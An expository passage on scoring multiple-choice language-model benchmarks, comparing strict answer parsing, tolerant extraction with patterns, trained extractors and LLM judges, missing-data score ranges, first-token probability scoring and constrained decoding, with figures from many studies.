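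This argument is convincing only if the test uses the same prompt and parser as the product. A developer who saw a score of 0 out of 200 would probably read a few replies, notice the missing line, and change the prompt or the parser before paying for fine-tuning. Evaluators can also change the prompt. When Claude 3 answered MMLU questions in full sentences, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) added "Answer with only a single letter" to the prompt. This keeps the strict rule but makes the model more likely to follow it. In a chat window, where a person reads the reply, a missing ANSWER line usually doesn't matter.

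A strict score therefore describes a whole system. It is the share of questions on which the model, with this prompt and this parser, returned a correct, usable answer. If the script makes no extraction or matching errors, the score is also a lower bound on the model's accuracy had all its answers been readable. It can be evidence that one model knows more than another, or that training improved a model's reasoning, when nearly every reply in the comparison was readable. Strozzi's original scores for Qwen3.5-4B don't meet that condition. They are good evidence that fine-tuning made the model easier for other software to use, but very weak evidence that it improved the model's reasoning.

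## The view that scorers should recover the answer the model meant

Strozzi reports two sets of scores for Qwen3.5-4B, and advocates of tolerant extraction would say that only the judge's are informative about the model's reasoning. A knowledge test is meant to measure whether a model knows, for example, how many sounds *dh* stands for in *fedha*. A model that replies "A, because Swahili writes this consonant with two letters" has shown that it knows, even though it added an explanation.

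In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) extend this argument to irrelevant replies. They consider it unreasonable to count these as errors, because the test is about knowledge and reasoning as well as following instructions. But an irrelevant reply contains no answer to recover, so tolerant extraction can't settle how to score it.

A strict format can also change which answer the model gives. In an example from *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, a question asks what a desert environment is like, and option C is "arid and parched". When the model could write freely, it discussed low rainfall and ended by saying that the most probable answer might be C. A regular expression found no answer in this reply, but a human reader and the xFinder extractor found C. When the prompt restricted the format, the model gave a wrong answer that every method could extract, "Answer: D", which stood for "dry,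 damp, and lush".

### How tolerant scorers find an answer

The simplest tolerant scorer is an ordered list of text patterns. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, tested models on exam questions in 91 languages. Their prompt allowed any amount of reasoning but required the final letter inside an answer tag, a pair of markers around the answer. The scorer tries these patterns in order:

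1. a tag containing only an option letter
2. a tag containing a letter and something else, such as "A."
3. no tag, but a reply that is just a letter
4. no tag, but a reply that starts with a letter, punctuation and further text
5. a phrase such as "the answer is A"

Any other reply scores zero. Romanou and colleagues began with the first pattern alone, which gives the strict score. They added the other four after looking at how models replied.

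A list like this still misses "One single sound", because the scorer would have to recognize the text of an option. Lelièvre and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 5 to judge such replies when none of their six patterns match. The judge receives the question, the reply and the expected answer, and can only return yes or no on whether the reply indicates the correct letter. A reply that chooses nothing therefore presumably gets the same verdict as a wrong choice.

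*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a judge as a fallback, but shows it only the last 20 tokens of the reply. This prevents the judge from giving credit for a correct option that the model mentioned earlier and then rejected. The limit could also cut off the real answer. One reason the patterns fail in that study is that some replies end with a long conversational closing, which may fill all 20 tokens.

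xFinder is a model trained only to extract answers. Yu and colleagues collected replies from ten models, and GPT-4 labelled the answer in each training example twice, using different prompts. People relabelled the examples on which the two labels disagreed, along with all the mathematics questions. The final training set had 26,900 examples, which Yu and colleagues used to fine-tune 19 small models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

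The extractor receives the question, the options and the reply, but not the answer key. It looks for a sentence that states the final answer, either by label or in other words. If several sentences qualify, it takes the one that follows the reasoning. If there is no reasoning to separate them, it returns "No valid answer", so a reply such as "A or C" gets no credit.

The table covers lettered questions from benchmarks that were not in the training data. The first column of figures gives the percentage of replies for which each method's extraction was correct. The second gives the percentage that the method correctly marked as right or wrong.

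| Method | Correct extraction | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| UltraEval patterns | 59.5 | 78.4 |
| lm-evaluation-harness patterns | 65.9 | 81.2 |
| OpenCompass patterns | 77.5 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4 | 65.8 | 90.2 |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.5 | 97.5 |

(GPT-4 did the two tasks separately, with different prompts.) The pattern-based methods look much better in the second column because a wrong answer is correctly marked wrong even if the parser never finds it. Reporting only the accuracy of a scorer's verdicts can therefore hide many failed extractions.

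The prompts behind these replies did not ask for a standard closing sentence. On another test set, whose prompts did, the lm-evaluation-harness patterns extracted 85.0% of lettered answers correctly. The table also covers 2024 versions of the frameworks and GPT-4, so it is better evidence that a small trained extractor can work than of how today's tools compare.

Two other methods do not search the reply for a letter. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small text-reading model to mark replies right or wrong. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, give the model its own reasoning back, followed by "Answer:", and take the option to which it then assigns the highest probability. They call this Answer Regeneration. On MMLU, each of five reasoning models scored between 1.2 and 5.0 points higher with this method than with the best of five pattern rules for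 that model.

### One reply, several recorded answers

Suppose a model answers the *fedha* question like this: "Not C, although English gives each letter its own sound. A digraph like this stands for one single sound." This response clearly matches option A. The table shows what different scoring rules would record.

| Rule | Recorded answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The five patterns of *INCLUDE-2.0* | none | wrong |
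| First capital option letter standing alone | C | wrong |
| Last capital option letter standing alone | A | correct |
| Most frequent option letter | tie between A and C | depends on the tie rule |
| Human reader | A | correct |

The first-letter rule records the option the model rejected. The last-letter rule gives the right result, but only because it counts the article "A" as an answer.

Developers know about some of these problems. The pattern in *SpatialViz-Bench* keeps "All" and "Backward" from counting as A and B, but it still counts the article "A" as an answer. *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation* has a person resolve ties, which works as long as there are few.

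Jo and colleagues found a reply in which Qwen3-32B had put the text of its chosen option in a typeset box without giving the letter. A rule that took the last single capital letter recorded C, which was a unit of measurement in the option's text. Questions that ask which statement is *not* correct also cause scoring errors. A model will often work through the true statements first, and a pattern that matches "B is correct" then records one of them.

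The right score is less obvious when the reasoning and the final letter disagree. In the reply "The two letters make one sound, so the answer is C," the reasoning supports A, and a generous grader might conclude that the model meant A. But the task was to choose an answer, and the model chose C. xFinder's definition sensibly takes the answer stated after the reasoning. A scorer that changes the letter to fit the reasoning is grading the explanation instead of the choice. Answer Regeneration carries some of this risk, since Jo and colleagues acknowledge that the regenerated answer sometimes differs from one the model had stated explicitly.

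### Judges that give too much credit

The best evidence against relying on LLM judges comes from *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave ten small open models MMLU questions in six languages and asked for an option letter with a brief justification. The judge, M-Prometheus-14B, is an open model built for grading in many languages, and it received the question, the options and the correct answer. Human reviewers graded a sample of the same replies without seeing the judge's grades.

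The judge marked 66.0% of the sampled replies correct, and the reviewers 37.9%. Part of this gap exists because the reviewers also failed replies that had the right letter but a wrong justification. Matching only the letters to the key gives about 52%. The judge's score is still 14 points too high by that measure, and it accepted 55 replies in which the model had chosen the wrong option.

Errors like these don't just raise every score. Let $p$ be the true share of correct choices, $f$ the share of wrong choices that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of right choices that it rejects. The judge then reports

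$$p(1-m) + (1-p)f.$$

If $m$ and $f$ are the same for two groups of replies, the reported gap between them is

$$(1-m-f)(p_1-p_2),$$

which is smaller than the real gap. In this sample, $f$ was roughly 37% and $m$ roughly 7%, so the judge should have reported a bit more than half of any real difference. By letter matching, the models were 19.8 points more accurate on English questions than on Hindi ones. The formula predicts a reported gap of about 11 points, but the judge's labels gave only 3.8. It was probably more lenient with answers to the Hindi questions, so a team that trusted it would have concluded that the models handled both languages almost equally well.

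A defender of tolerant extraction can reply that Yeom and colleagues replaced the judge for these questions with a simple alternative, extracting the letters with patterns that included a loose rule for a letter alone on the first line. The patterns left only 1.5% of 345,600 replies without an answer. In the human sample, matching the extracted letter to the key agreed with the reviewers' verdict on the chosen option 98.1% of the time. So the study is strong evidence against asking a judge whether a whole reply is correct, but not against recovering the letter from a reply that breaks the format.

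The judge also sometimes returned malformed verdicts, which Yeom and colleagues counted as "incorrect". Reviewers could assess 41 of these cases across the study's three benchmarks, and in nine of them the answer being judged was correct.

### Extractors that help with the answer

An extractor should only read the reply, but a capable model used as an extractor may also know the answer to the question. Jo and colleagues tested this, in effect, by having one model finish another's reasoning. When an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model based on Llama produced both the reasoning and the final answer, it scored 68.8% on MMLU. When Qwen3-8B gave the final answer from the same reasoning, the score was 72.5%. Qwen may have been better at finding the conclusion, or it may have corrected some mistakes. In either case, 3.7 points of the score depended on a model that was not being tested. Jo and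 colleagues recommend using the tested model for both steps to avoid this outside help.

Even then, Answer Regeneration can produce an answer instead of recovering one the model wrote. Between 2.8% and 6.8% of the outputs in that study stopped before the model had finished reasoning, and the method still returned an option for them. That option may be a fair estimate of what the model would have chosen.

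Showing the judge the answer key creates a similar problem. Lelièvre and colleagues gave their judge the key, and the judge came from the same company as the model whose answers it recovered most often. Across the English and Swahili tests, Claude Sonnet 5 recovered 68 answers by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and marked 65 of them (96%) correct, compared with 85% of the answers that the patterns could read. The gap may have arisen because Claude Sonnet 4.5 added explanations to questions it found easy. Lelièvre and colleagues also checked whether judges favoured models from their own company and found no meaningful effect, but they tested this on short written answers, not on the recovered letters. An extractor such as xFinder never receives the key, so the key cannot influence which letter it recovers.

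### Cost, changing judges and wordy replies

Cost was a serious objection to using a language model as the judge in 2024. Yu and colleagues paid about $5 for GPT-4 to judge 800 replies, or roughly $77 per model for a test the size of MMLU-Pro. The smallest xFinder model judged the same 800 replies for about two cents. A judge used only as a fallback is also cheap if pattern matching extracts most of the answers first, so for current models cost is a weak reason to prefer strict scoring.

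A stronger objection is that the score depends on the choice of judge. Jo and colleagues had several models grade the same answers by Qwen3-32B to open-ended trivia questions. The score was 49.5% with Qwen3-14B as the grader, 3.1% with Qwen3-32B itself, and 93.9% with the Llama-based DeepSeek model. Checks against human verdicts showed that Qwen3-32B kept answering "incorrect" even for correct answers, while the DeepSeek model tended to answer "correct". Finding a letter is much easier than grading trivia, so extractors should usually differ far less. But if the judge is a commercial model, the benchmark may still lose it when the company retires that version. An open extractor with fixed weights can be rerun years later, and if the benchmark also publishes the raw replies, anyone can score them again.

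Another worry is that lenient scoring rewards models for being wordy. A long reply mentions more options, which gives a loose pattern or a lenient judge more chances to find the right one. Some of this apparent advantage comes only from removing a penalty, since strict scoring marks wordy models down even when their choice is clear. A careful fallback also doesn't have to be lenient. For example, the judge used by Lelièvre and colleagues rejected most of Qwen3-1.7B's unread answers in English. The risk is greater with rules that credit any mention of the correct letter, or with a judge that grades the whole reply on whether it sounds right.

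Romanou and colleagues raise a more basic objection, although they use a tolerant scorer themselves. They concede that asking for a specified format may test instruction-following as well as regional knowledge, but they consider instruction-following "often a minimal requirement" for a useful model. Someone who agrees can still want both strict and tolerant scores. A model that scores 60% on the first and 80% on the second needs a better prompt or parser, while one that scores 60% on both needs more knowledge.

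### What a tolerant scorer should publish

A tolerant score is only as credible as the evidence that the scorer reads replies correctly, and the published checks vary a lot. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that its patterns had read 98.5% of 200 random replies correctly when checked by hand. Three errors in 200 are compatible with a true error rate of about 0.5% to 4.3%. The study compares 31 models, so an even sample would contain six or seven replies from each, and a parser that often misread one model's replies could easily pass this test.

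*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a multilingual model, defends its choice of an LLM judge with a larger check. A human annotator compared 1,200 replies with the answer key, 100 for each combination of three models and four benchmarks. The report then correlates the human verdicts with those of the patterns and the judge. This is a better sample, but a correlation doesn't show whether a scorer's mistakes raise or lower the scores. To work that out, readers need to know how many wrong answers the scorer accepted and how many right answers it rejected for each model.

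Yeom and colleagues come closest to a good standard. They drew their sample before the judge had finished, covering every combination of model, benchmark, question language and requested reply language. They hid the models' names and the judge's verdicts from the reviewers, and they published confidence intervals. Their main weakness is that they settled the final extraction rules after the reviewers had finished and measured agreement on the same sample rather than a fresh one, so the 98.1% may be slightly too high.

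The sample should include replies that the scorer parsed without the fallback as well as those it sent there. Khatun and Brown found most of their parser's errors among replies for which it had reported a letter, so a check limited to the replies it couldn't parse would have missed those errors.

Benchmark reports should also include the patterns in the order they are tried, the judge's exact version and prompt, and the strict score next to the tolerant one. Romanou and colleagues show what share of each model's replies each pattern matched, and Lelièvre and colleagues record which method produced each verdict. These records let readers see which models' scores depend on a judge's reading of prose rather than on plain letters, and check those scores more closely.

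## The view that unusable replies are missing data

Even a good extractor finds no answer in some replies. Strict scoring counts these replies as wrong, while leaving them out assumes the model would have been right on them as often as on the rest. People who treat them as missing data make neither assumption, because the scorer doesn't know whether the model would have been right. Similarly, a pollster who gets no answer at a house doesn't record a vote against the candidate. On this view, a benchmark should report the delivery rate (the share of replies with a usable answer), the conditional accuracy (the share of those answers that are correct), and how far the missing answers could move the score.

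The comparison with a poll isn't perfect, because a model that replies "A or C" may have no single answer, while a voter who doesn't open the door may still have a preference. The range of possible scores allows for this, because its lower end gives no credit for any missing answer.

### The range of possible scores

The range follows from the earlier formula for accuracy on the full set of questions, $d\,a + (1-d)\,b$. The only unknown is $b$, the accuracy on the lost questions, which must lie between 0 and 1. Putting in those two values gives the limits for $p$, the share of questions on which the model had the right answer:

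$$d\,a \;\le\; p \;\le\; d\,a + (1-d).$$

The lower limit is the strict score. The width of the range is the failure rate, $1-d$, regardless of the model's accuracy. Each of the usual scoring conventions amounts to choosing a value for $b$. Zero credit sets it to 0, random guessing among $k$ options sets it to $1/k$ on average, and exclusion sets it to $a$.

The table compares the model from the earlier examples, here called X, with two other invented models on the same 1,000 questions.

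| Model | Readable answers | Correct answers | Conditional accuracy | Possible scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 900 | 720 | 80.0% | 72.0–82.0% |
| Y | 980 | 735 | 75.0% | 73.5–75.5% |
| Z | 980 | 843 | 86.0% | 84.3–86.3% |

Z is better than X on this test whatever the lost replies contained. Even if X had been right on all 100 of its lost questions, it would have scored only 82.0%. X and Y are harder to compare, because Y's range of possible scores lies inside X's. Y leads by 1.5 points under strict scoring, but X leads by 5 points on conditional accuracy.

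Two models' ranges don't overlap if the gap between their strict scores is larger than the lower-scoring model's failure rate. Z's strict score is 12.3 points above X's, and X failed on 10% of the questions, so their ranges don't overlap. Z's failures don't affect the comparison because its strict score already counts them as wrong.

When ranges overlap, a useful comparison is how many of its lost questions a model would have had to answer correctly to match the other model. X needs 15 correct answers out of 100 to match Y's strict score and 35 to match the top of Y's range. Guessing among four options would give it about 25. X is therefore ahead if it would have done somewhat better than guessing on those questions, and a reader can judge how likely that is.

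The range covers only the uncertainty from missing answers. A different sample of questions would also have changed the scores, and a confidence interval is the usual way to express that uncertainty. Adding questions narrows the confidence interval, but the range stays as wide if the failure rate doesn't change.

### Missing at random and not at random

If an unreliable connection loses replies by chance, the lost questions resemble the rest, and dropping them does little harm. Statisticians call this "missing completely at random". Under a weaker condition, "missing at random", failures may depend on something the scorer can see, such as the subject of the question, but within a subject, the lost answers are as likely to be correct as the readable ones. Answers are "not missing at random" if failure still depends on the answer itself, for example because a model hedges at length when it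 is unsure.

Suppose a test has 500 history questions and 500 maths questions. A model gives readable answers to all the history questions and gets 450 right. In maths it often hits the length limit, so it gives only 300 readable answers and gets 150 right. Its conditional accuracy is 600 out of 800, or 75%. If the maths failures are missing at random, this is too high, because the model would have got half of the 200 lost maths questions right, for an accuracy of 70% on the full test.

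But perhaps the model mostly hits the limit on problems it can't solve, in which case the true figure would be closer to the strict score of 60%. The 800 readable answers are the same in both cases, so analyzing them can't show which explanation is right. To find out, someone has to examine the lost replies or run the questions again.

### A test that lost three-quarters of its answers

The most detailed evidence comes from labelling tasks, in which a model answers true or false, or yes or no, instead of giving an option letter. The range is calculated the same way for both kinds of task, because it depends only on how many answers were readable and how many of those were correct. The failure rates don't apply to exam questions, and a random guess is right half the time with two labels but a quarter of the time with four letters.

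*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) tests whether models notice that a number in a claim doesn't match the evidence. One example changes a US unemployment rate from 3.5% to "six percent", making a true claim false. The model receives the claim and the evidence and has to return a JSON object with the label true or false. The paper compares Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before and after fine-tuning on claims with altered numbers.

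Their Spanish test included 717 true claims that had been altered to make them false. The original model failed to return a parseable label for 75.6% of them. It labeled 129 of the other 175 correctly, so its accuracy was 73.71% on the claims with a parseable label and 17.99% on all 717. The fine-tuned model labeled every claim and got 97.07% right.

Aarnes and Setty write that the original model's true value lies between its two figures. That holds only if the model would have been no more accurate on the lost claims than on the ones it answered. Without this assumption, the range extends to 93.6%. The fine-tuned model still scores higher, so we can tell which model did better even though the range is more than 75 points wide.

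Dropping the unusable replies also changes the mix of claims that are scored. The original model gave no usable answer to 42.5% of the claims that were false before any alteration, and it was 97.4% accurate on the rest. On claims that an alteration had made false, it gave unusable replies far more often and was far less accurate when it did answer. Accuracy over all the answered claims therefore gives too much weight to the easy ones.

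Across all 16,460 Spanish claims, the original model's range is 53.3% to 98.0%, which includes the fine-tuned model's 97.36%. But to match that score, the original model would have needed to be right on about 98.5% of the 7,370 claims for which it gave no usable answer. The fine-tuned model was right on 98.8% of the claims that both models answered, and its overall score implies that it was right on only about 95.6% of those 7,370, so they were probably harder. It's very unlikely that the original model would have done better on them than the model trained for the task.

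On AVeriTeC, an English set of 750 claims, the same reasoning doesn't show which model is more accurate. The original model's range is 59.6% to 97.1%, which includes the fine-tuned model's score of 93.2%. To match that score, the original would have needed to get about 90% of its 281 lost claims right, and the fine-tuned model got about 91% of them right. Aarnes and Setty sensibly describe the benefit of fine-tuning here as better coverage, meaning a higher delivery rate, rather than better accuracy.

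Lost answers can also be correct more often than readable ones, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's were in the English test by Lelièvre and colleagues. The same happened when Aarnes and Setty gave the original model a longer prompt with a short example of each kind of alteration. On 6,175 English claims, their parser rejected 3,599 replies (58.3%), mostly because the model had added an explanation to a valid label. A looser parser recovered all but 115 of them. Of the replies that the first parser accepted, 85.68% were correct, and the published totals imply that about 93% of the recovered ones were. Accuracy on the full set was therefore at least 88%, which is higher than the conditional accuracy and so higher than both of the usual figures.

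The direction of the error also depended on the type of claim, so no single correction to the conditional accuracy could have fixed it for every type. Including the recovered replies raised average accuracy from 72.2% to 78.5% on claims that an alteration had made false, but lowered it from 79.1% to 71.5% on altered claims that were still true.

### When an experiment changes the failure rate

Missing answers cause a further problem when researchers compare two conditions and one produces more failures. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) investigated whether models can detect alterations to their internal computation. Ferrara changed some of the intermediate values inside a model and then asked it whether anything had changed. In sham runs, Ferrara asked the same question without altering anything. A model that could detect the alterations should report a change more often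 in the altered runs than in the sham runs.

In tests on three models, 14.4% of replies were unparseable after an alteration, compared with 11.1% in the sham runs. Suppose a model guesses, reporting a change in half of its parseable replies under both conditions. If the scorer counts every unparseable reply as "no change reported", the model appears to report changes 42.8% of the time after real alterations and 44.5% of the time in sham runs, a difference due entirely to the different rates of unparseable replies.

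Ferrara's results moved in the same direction. Ferrara used a standard measure of how well the reports separate altered runs from sham runs, where zero means not at all. Dropping the failures gave 0.022 (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.046), while counting them as no evidence of a change gave −0.061 (−0.103 to −0.022). Because the sign depends on the scoring rule, Ferrara doesn't treat either result as evidence that the models can or can't detect the alterations.

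Counting failures as zero can also make a model appear to have an ability it hasn't shown. In another test, Qwen2.5-0.5B failed to give a readable report in more than 80% of runs, which left only ten pairs in which both replies were readable. The model scored zero on those pairs, but its score rose to 0.83 when Ferrara counted the failures as zero evidence, almost entirely because the failures were unevenly spread. Ferrara warns that when most replies fail, the score under this rule is a mislabeled parse rate.

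Neither rule gives the full range. For a difference between two conditions, the width of the range is the sum of the two failure rates, or 25.5 percentage points for the rates above. Ferrara's largest test puts a very tight limit on how much better than chance the models could be, but only for the 11,216 pairs in which both replies were readable.

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, did calculate the extremes. Twelve models made yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a forum comment was appropriate or code was ready for use. They judged each item either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier judgements, and Temkit measured how much the earlier judgements changed the answer. Of the 84,088 replies, 5,965 (7.09%) contained no readable yes or no. The rate was 9.71% in new conversations and 6.29% to 7.38% in the others, so failures again depended on the condition.

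With the failures left out, the average effect was −0.17 standard deviations. Temkit then filled in every missing answer in two ways. Answers chosen to shrink the effect as much as possible gave −0.025, and answers chosen to enlarge it as much as possible gave −0.32. Both estimates are negative, but −0.025 is only about a seventh of the original estimate and would not be statistically significant after the study's correction for multiple tests. A 7% failure rate can change the estimate this much because the effect itself is small, at about five percentage points.

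Temkit considers both extremes implausible, since each would require all the missing answers to push the result in the same direction. That seems right, but there is less evidence about where between them the true result lies. Claude Opus 4.6 failed on 22.3% of its replies, often by writing a conditional answer instead of yes or no. Temkit calls these failures roughly missing at random because their rate didn't vary significantly between conditions. But similar rates don't show that the missing answers would have resembled the others, since Opus might have hedged mainly on items where it leaned towards "no". Removing Opus altogether is a stronger check, and it left the overall effect at −0.17.

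### Are the ranges too wide to rank models?

A critic could object that a range such as 53% to 98% doesn't help anyone choose a model. Its limits also assume that the model would have got all of its lost questions right or all of them wrong, which nobody believes. A leaderboard has to rank models, and conditional accuracy or a strict score at least makes that possible.

This isn't much of a problem for models that rarely fail. The five best models in Hung's test of answer formats failed at most 1.5% of the time, so their ranges are at most 1.5 points wide, narrow enough to separate models a few points apart. Separating models at the top of a leaderboard, where gaps can be under a tenth of a point, would require nearly every reply to be readable.

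Collecting more answers can often narrow a wide range. In the English version of the altered-claims test, adding two solved examples to the prompt cut the original Qwen3-8B's failure rate from 17.9% to 2.4% on claims that had become false. With the longer prompt, the looser parser cut the failure rate from 58.3% to 1.9%. A scorer can therefore combine tolerant extraction with missing-data methods, recovering the clear answers and giving a range for the rest, as long as the recovered answers are accurate.

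The failure rate has to be reported for each model, because an overall rate can hide large differences. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on simple arithmetic and reports a 98.7% success rate for answer extraction. If every model had lost 1.3% of its answers, each model's score range would be 1.3 points wide, but the overall rate doesn't show whether the losses were equal. In Temkit's study, the overall failure rate was 7.09%, but Qwen3 30B failed on 28.4% of its replies and DeepSeek V4 Flash on only 0.05%.

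Some comparisons will still have no clear winner. Ranking X and Y by a single score requires choosing a value for $b$, and readers may not notice that the order depends on this choice. A leaderboard that needs an order could sort by strict score and mark models with overlapping ranges as unresolved. It could also publish a best estimate, along with its assumptions about the lost answers. Both are more useful than the range alone, since the extremes are usually unlikely.

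A narrow range doesn't guarantee an accurate score, because it is calculated as if the answer key were correct. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audited a widely used collection of 400,000 scanned documents that models sort into 16 categories, and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, although the best published accuracy is 98.8%. A model that returned a valid category for every document would have a range of zero width, but its score could still be wrong by several points.

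## The view that tests should not depend on a freely written letter

Strict scoring, tolerant extraction and missing-data methods all start from a written reply and differ in what they do when it has no usable letter. Some researchers would rather change the test so that this can't happen. They read the answer from the model's probabilities, force the model to output a letter, or remove the options and compare the model's free-form answer with a reference answer.

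### Reading the letter from the probabilities

First-token scoring never lets the model write. The script records the option letter with the highest probability as the first token of the reply:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{i \in \{A,B,C,D\}} P(i \mid \text{prompt}).$$

This method always gives an answer, so the delivery rate is 100%. It is also fast. *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that running Qwen1.5-32B on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems with written solutions, took 7 hours. A multiple-choice version scored by first token took 13 minutes on the same machine.

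The weakness is that the script ignores every token except the answer letters. Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 90%, A 2% and each of the other letters less. The script records A, although the model would probably have opened with "Sure" and might then have chosen C.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024; not the MMLU-Pro team) measured how often a model's most probable first-token letter disagrees with its written reply. They gave six chat models 414 survey questions on public issues and trained a classifier to read the written replies. For Llama 2 7B, the two disagreed up to 66.2% of the time. Many of these written replies were refusals, so first-token scoring assigned the model an opinion it had declined to give.

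On MMLU, with a prompt that asked for a single letter, the results (in percent) were:

| Model | Letter and text disagree | Accuracy, written reply | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

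For Mistral 7B v0.1, the two methods disagreed on 15.1% of questions but gave nearly the same accuracy, because the disagreements almost cancelled out. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't show that two methods record the same answers.

An example in the prompt can also distort the probabilities. When the survey prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", C was the most probable first token for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, but its written answers were spread much more evenly. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were also more stable when the prompt changed.

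These models are long out of date, so the rates are only of historical interest, but the causes remain. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where the script would read the article "A" as option A. The paper's remedy is prefilling, in which the script writes the opening words of the reply and then reads the probabilities for the next token.

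Even a space can affect scores, because many models have separate tokens for "A" and for "A" with a space before it, and a script may look up the wrong one. In *Mind the Gap*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025) changed only whether the space was part of the letter's token, and Qwen 2.5 72B replaced Llama 3.1 70B as the best model on MMLU.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the recorded answer can be from what the model is about to write. The prompt quoted a reading question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the options. Several models began by answering the quoted question. In one case, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of almost 1 and the five numbers a combined probability of about five in a trillion. The script rescaled those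 five probabilities to add up to 1 and reported a forecast as usual. Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at predicting which questions a reader would get right.

Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the probabilities of the permitted options before rescaling them. If the median total is below 50%, the model would usually write something else. All nine models they checked on this prompt fell below 50%, and prefilling "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised all nine above it. The forecasts then beat chance at ranking questions, but their average squared error was still slightly worse than if they had always been 50%.

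A low total probability on the allowed answers suggests failure but doesn't prove it. In another test, the words "True" and "False" together had almost no probability, yet comparing their probabilities still predicted fairly well which trivia answers were correct. Checking the total requires token probabilities, so it can't be done on a commercial model whose API doesn't supply them.

First-token scoring also leaves current models no room to reason before they answer. Jo and colleagues' Answer Regeneration avoids this by letting the model reason first and reading the letter probabilities afterwards, but it loses most of first-token scoring's speed advantage.

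### A model that answered "A" 98.6% of the time

In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) compressed Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, by restricting the weights in 186 of its layers to three values each. The compressed model, Cloe, scored 22.97% on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25%. It chose A on 13,852 of the 14,042 questions. Half of Khatun and Brown's small models did the same. Counting how often each letter was chosen revealed this pattern, which the delivery rate and the range of possible scores would not have shown.

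Malik and colleagues then stopped using letters and scored the text of each option. If an option consists of the tokens $o_1, \dots, o_n$, its score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(o_t \mid \text{question}, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}),$$

and the option with the highest score is the model's answer. Dividing by $n$ keeps long options from losing merely because they have more tokens.

They also added two checks to catch models that always give the same answer. A result counted as evidence of ability only if accuracy was clearly above both chance and the score from always giving the most common answer. Accuracy averaged over the answer classes also had to be clearly above chance. Cloe's 62.7% on BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, failed because the model gave the same answer every time. Cloe's results on ten other benchmarks passed, including 54.7% on a science quiz.

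On MMLU, Cloe's new score was 27.3%, still close to chance. To test whether the knowledge was present but hidden, Malik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the correct option from a model's internal activity. The classifier was right 43.8% of the time for the original model and only about 26% for Cloe. Most of the knowledge was therefore gone, and the letter score had been roughly accurate for Cloe on this test.

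The new method was much less fair to the original model. That model scored 44.7% on MMLU with its own letter answers, but 27.0% when the option text was scored instead. Anyone who looked only at the new scores would conclude that compression had not hurt performance on MMLU. A replacement method needs to be tested on a model known to do well, as well as on the one whose letter answers look suspicious.

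### Forcing the model to choose

In constrained decoding, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero at each step and scales up the others so that they add up to 1. Suppose the correct letter has a probability of 45%, the other answer letters 15% together, and all other tokens 40%. If only answer letters are permitted, the correct letter's probability rises to 0.45/0.60, or 75%.

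In missing-data terms, this assumes that the lost replies to a question would have been right as often as the readable ones. If the software always takes the most probable letter and the model must answer at once, the method gives the same answer as first-token scoring.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that the restriction can't lower expected accuracy if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the correct answer is permitted. For a single letter the proof is short. If $p$ is the probability of the correct letter and $Z$ is the total for all permitted letters, the restricted probability is

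$$\frac{p}{Z} \ge p,$$

because $Z$ is at most 1. For longer answers, each token contributes a factor of this kind.

The proof assumes that a correct answer in an unreadable format is scored as wrong. It therefore shows that constrained decoding does at least as well as free writing under strict scoring, but free writing might do better under tolerant scoring, because a model that would have written "The answer is C" may still have A as its most probable single letter.

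Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on maths problems and on a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, but not on multiple-choice questions. On the puzzle, restricting the step that extracted a final answer from the model's finished reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 60.7% to 66.1%. Earlier studies found that models often do worse when they must reason inside a JSON object. Nguyen and colleagues saw this too but attribute it to the different prompt and format, since the restriction itself helped when both were held fixed. Their results support letting the model reason freely and restricting only the final answer, which added fewer than 15 tokens in their experiments.

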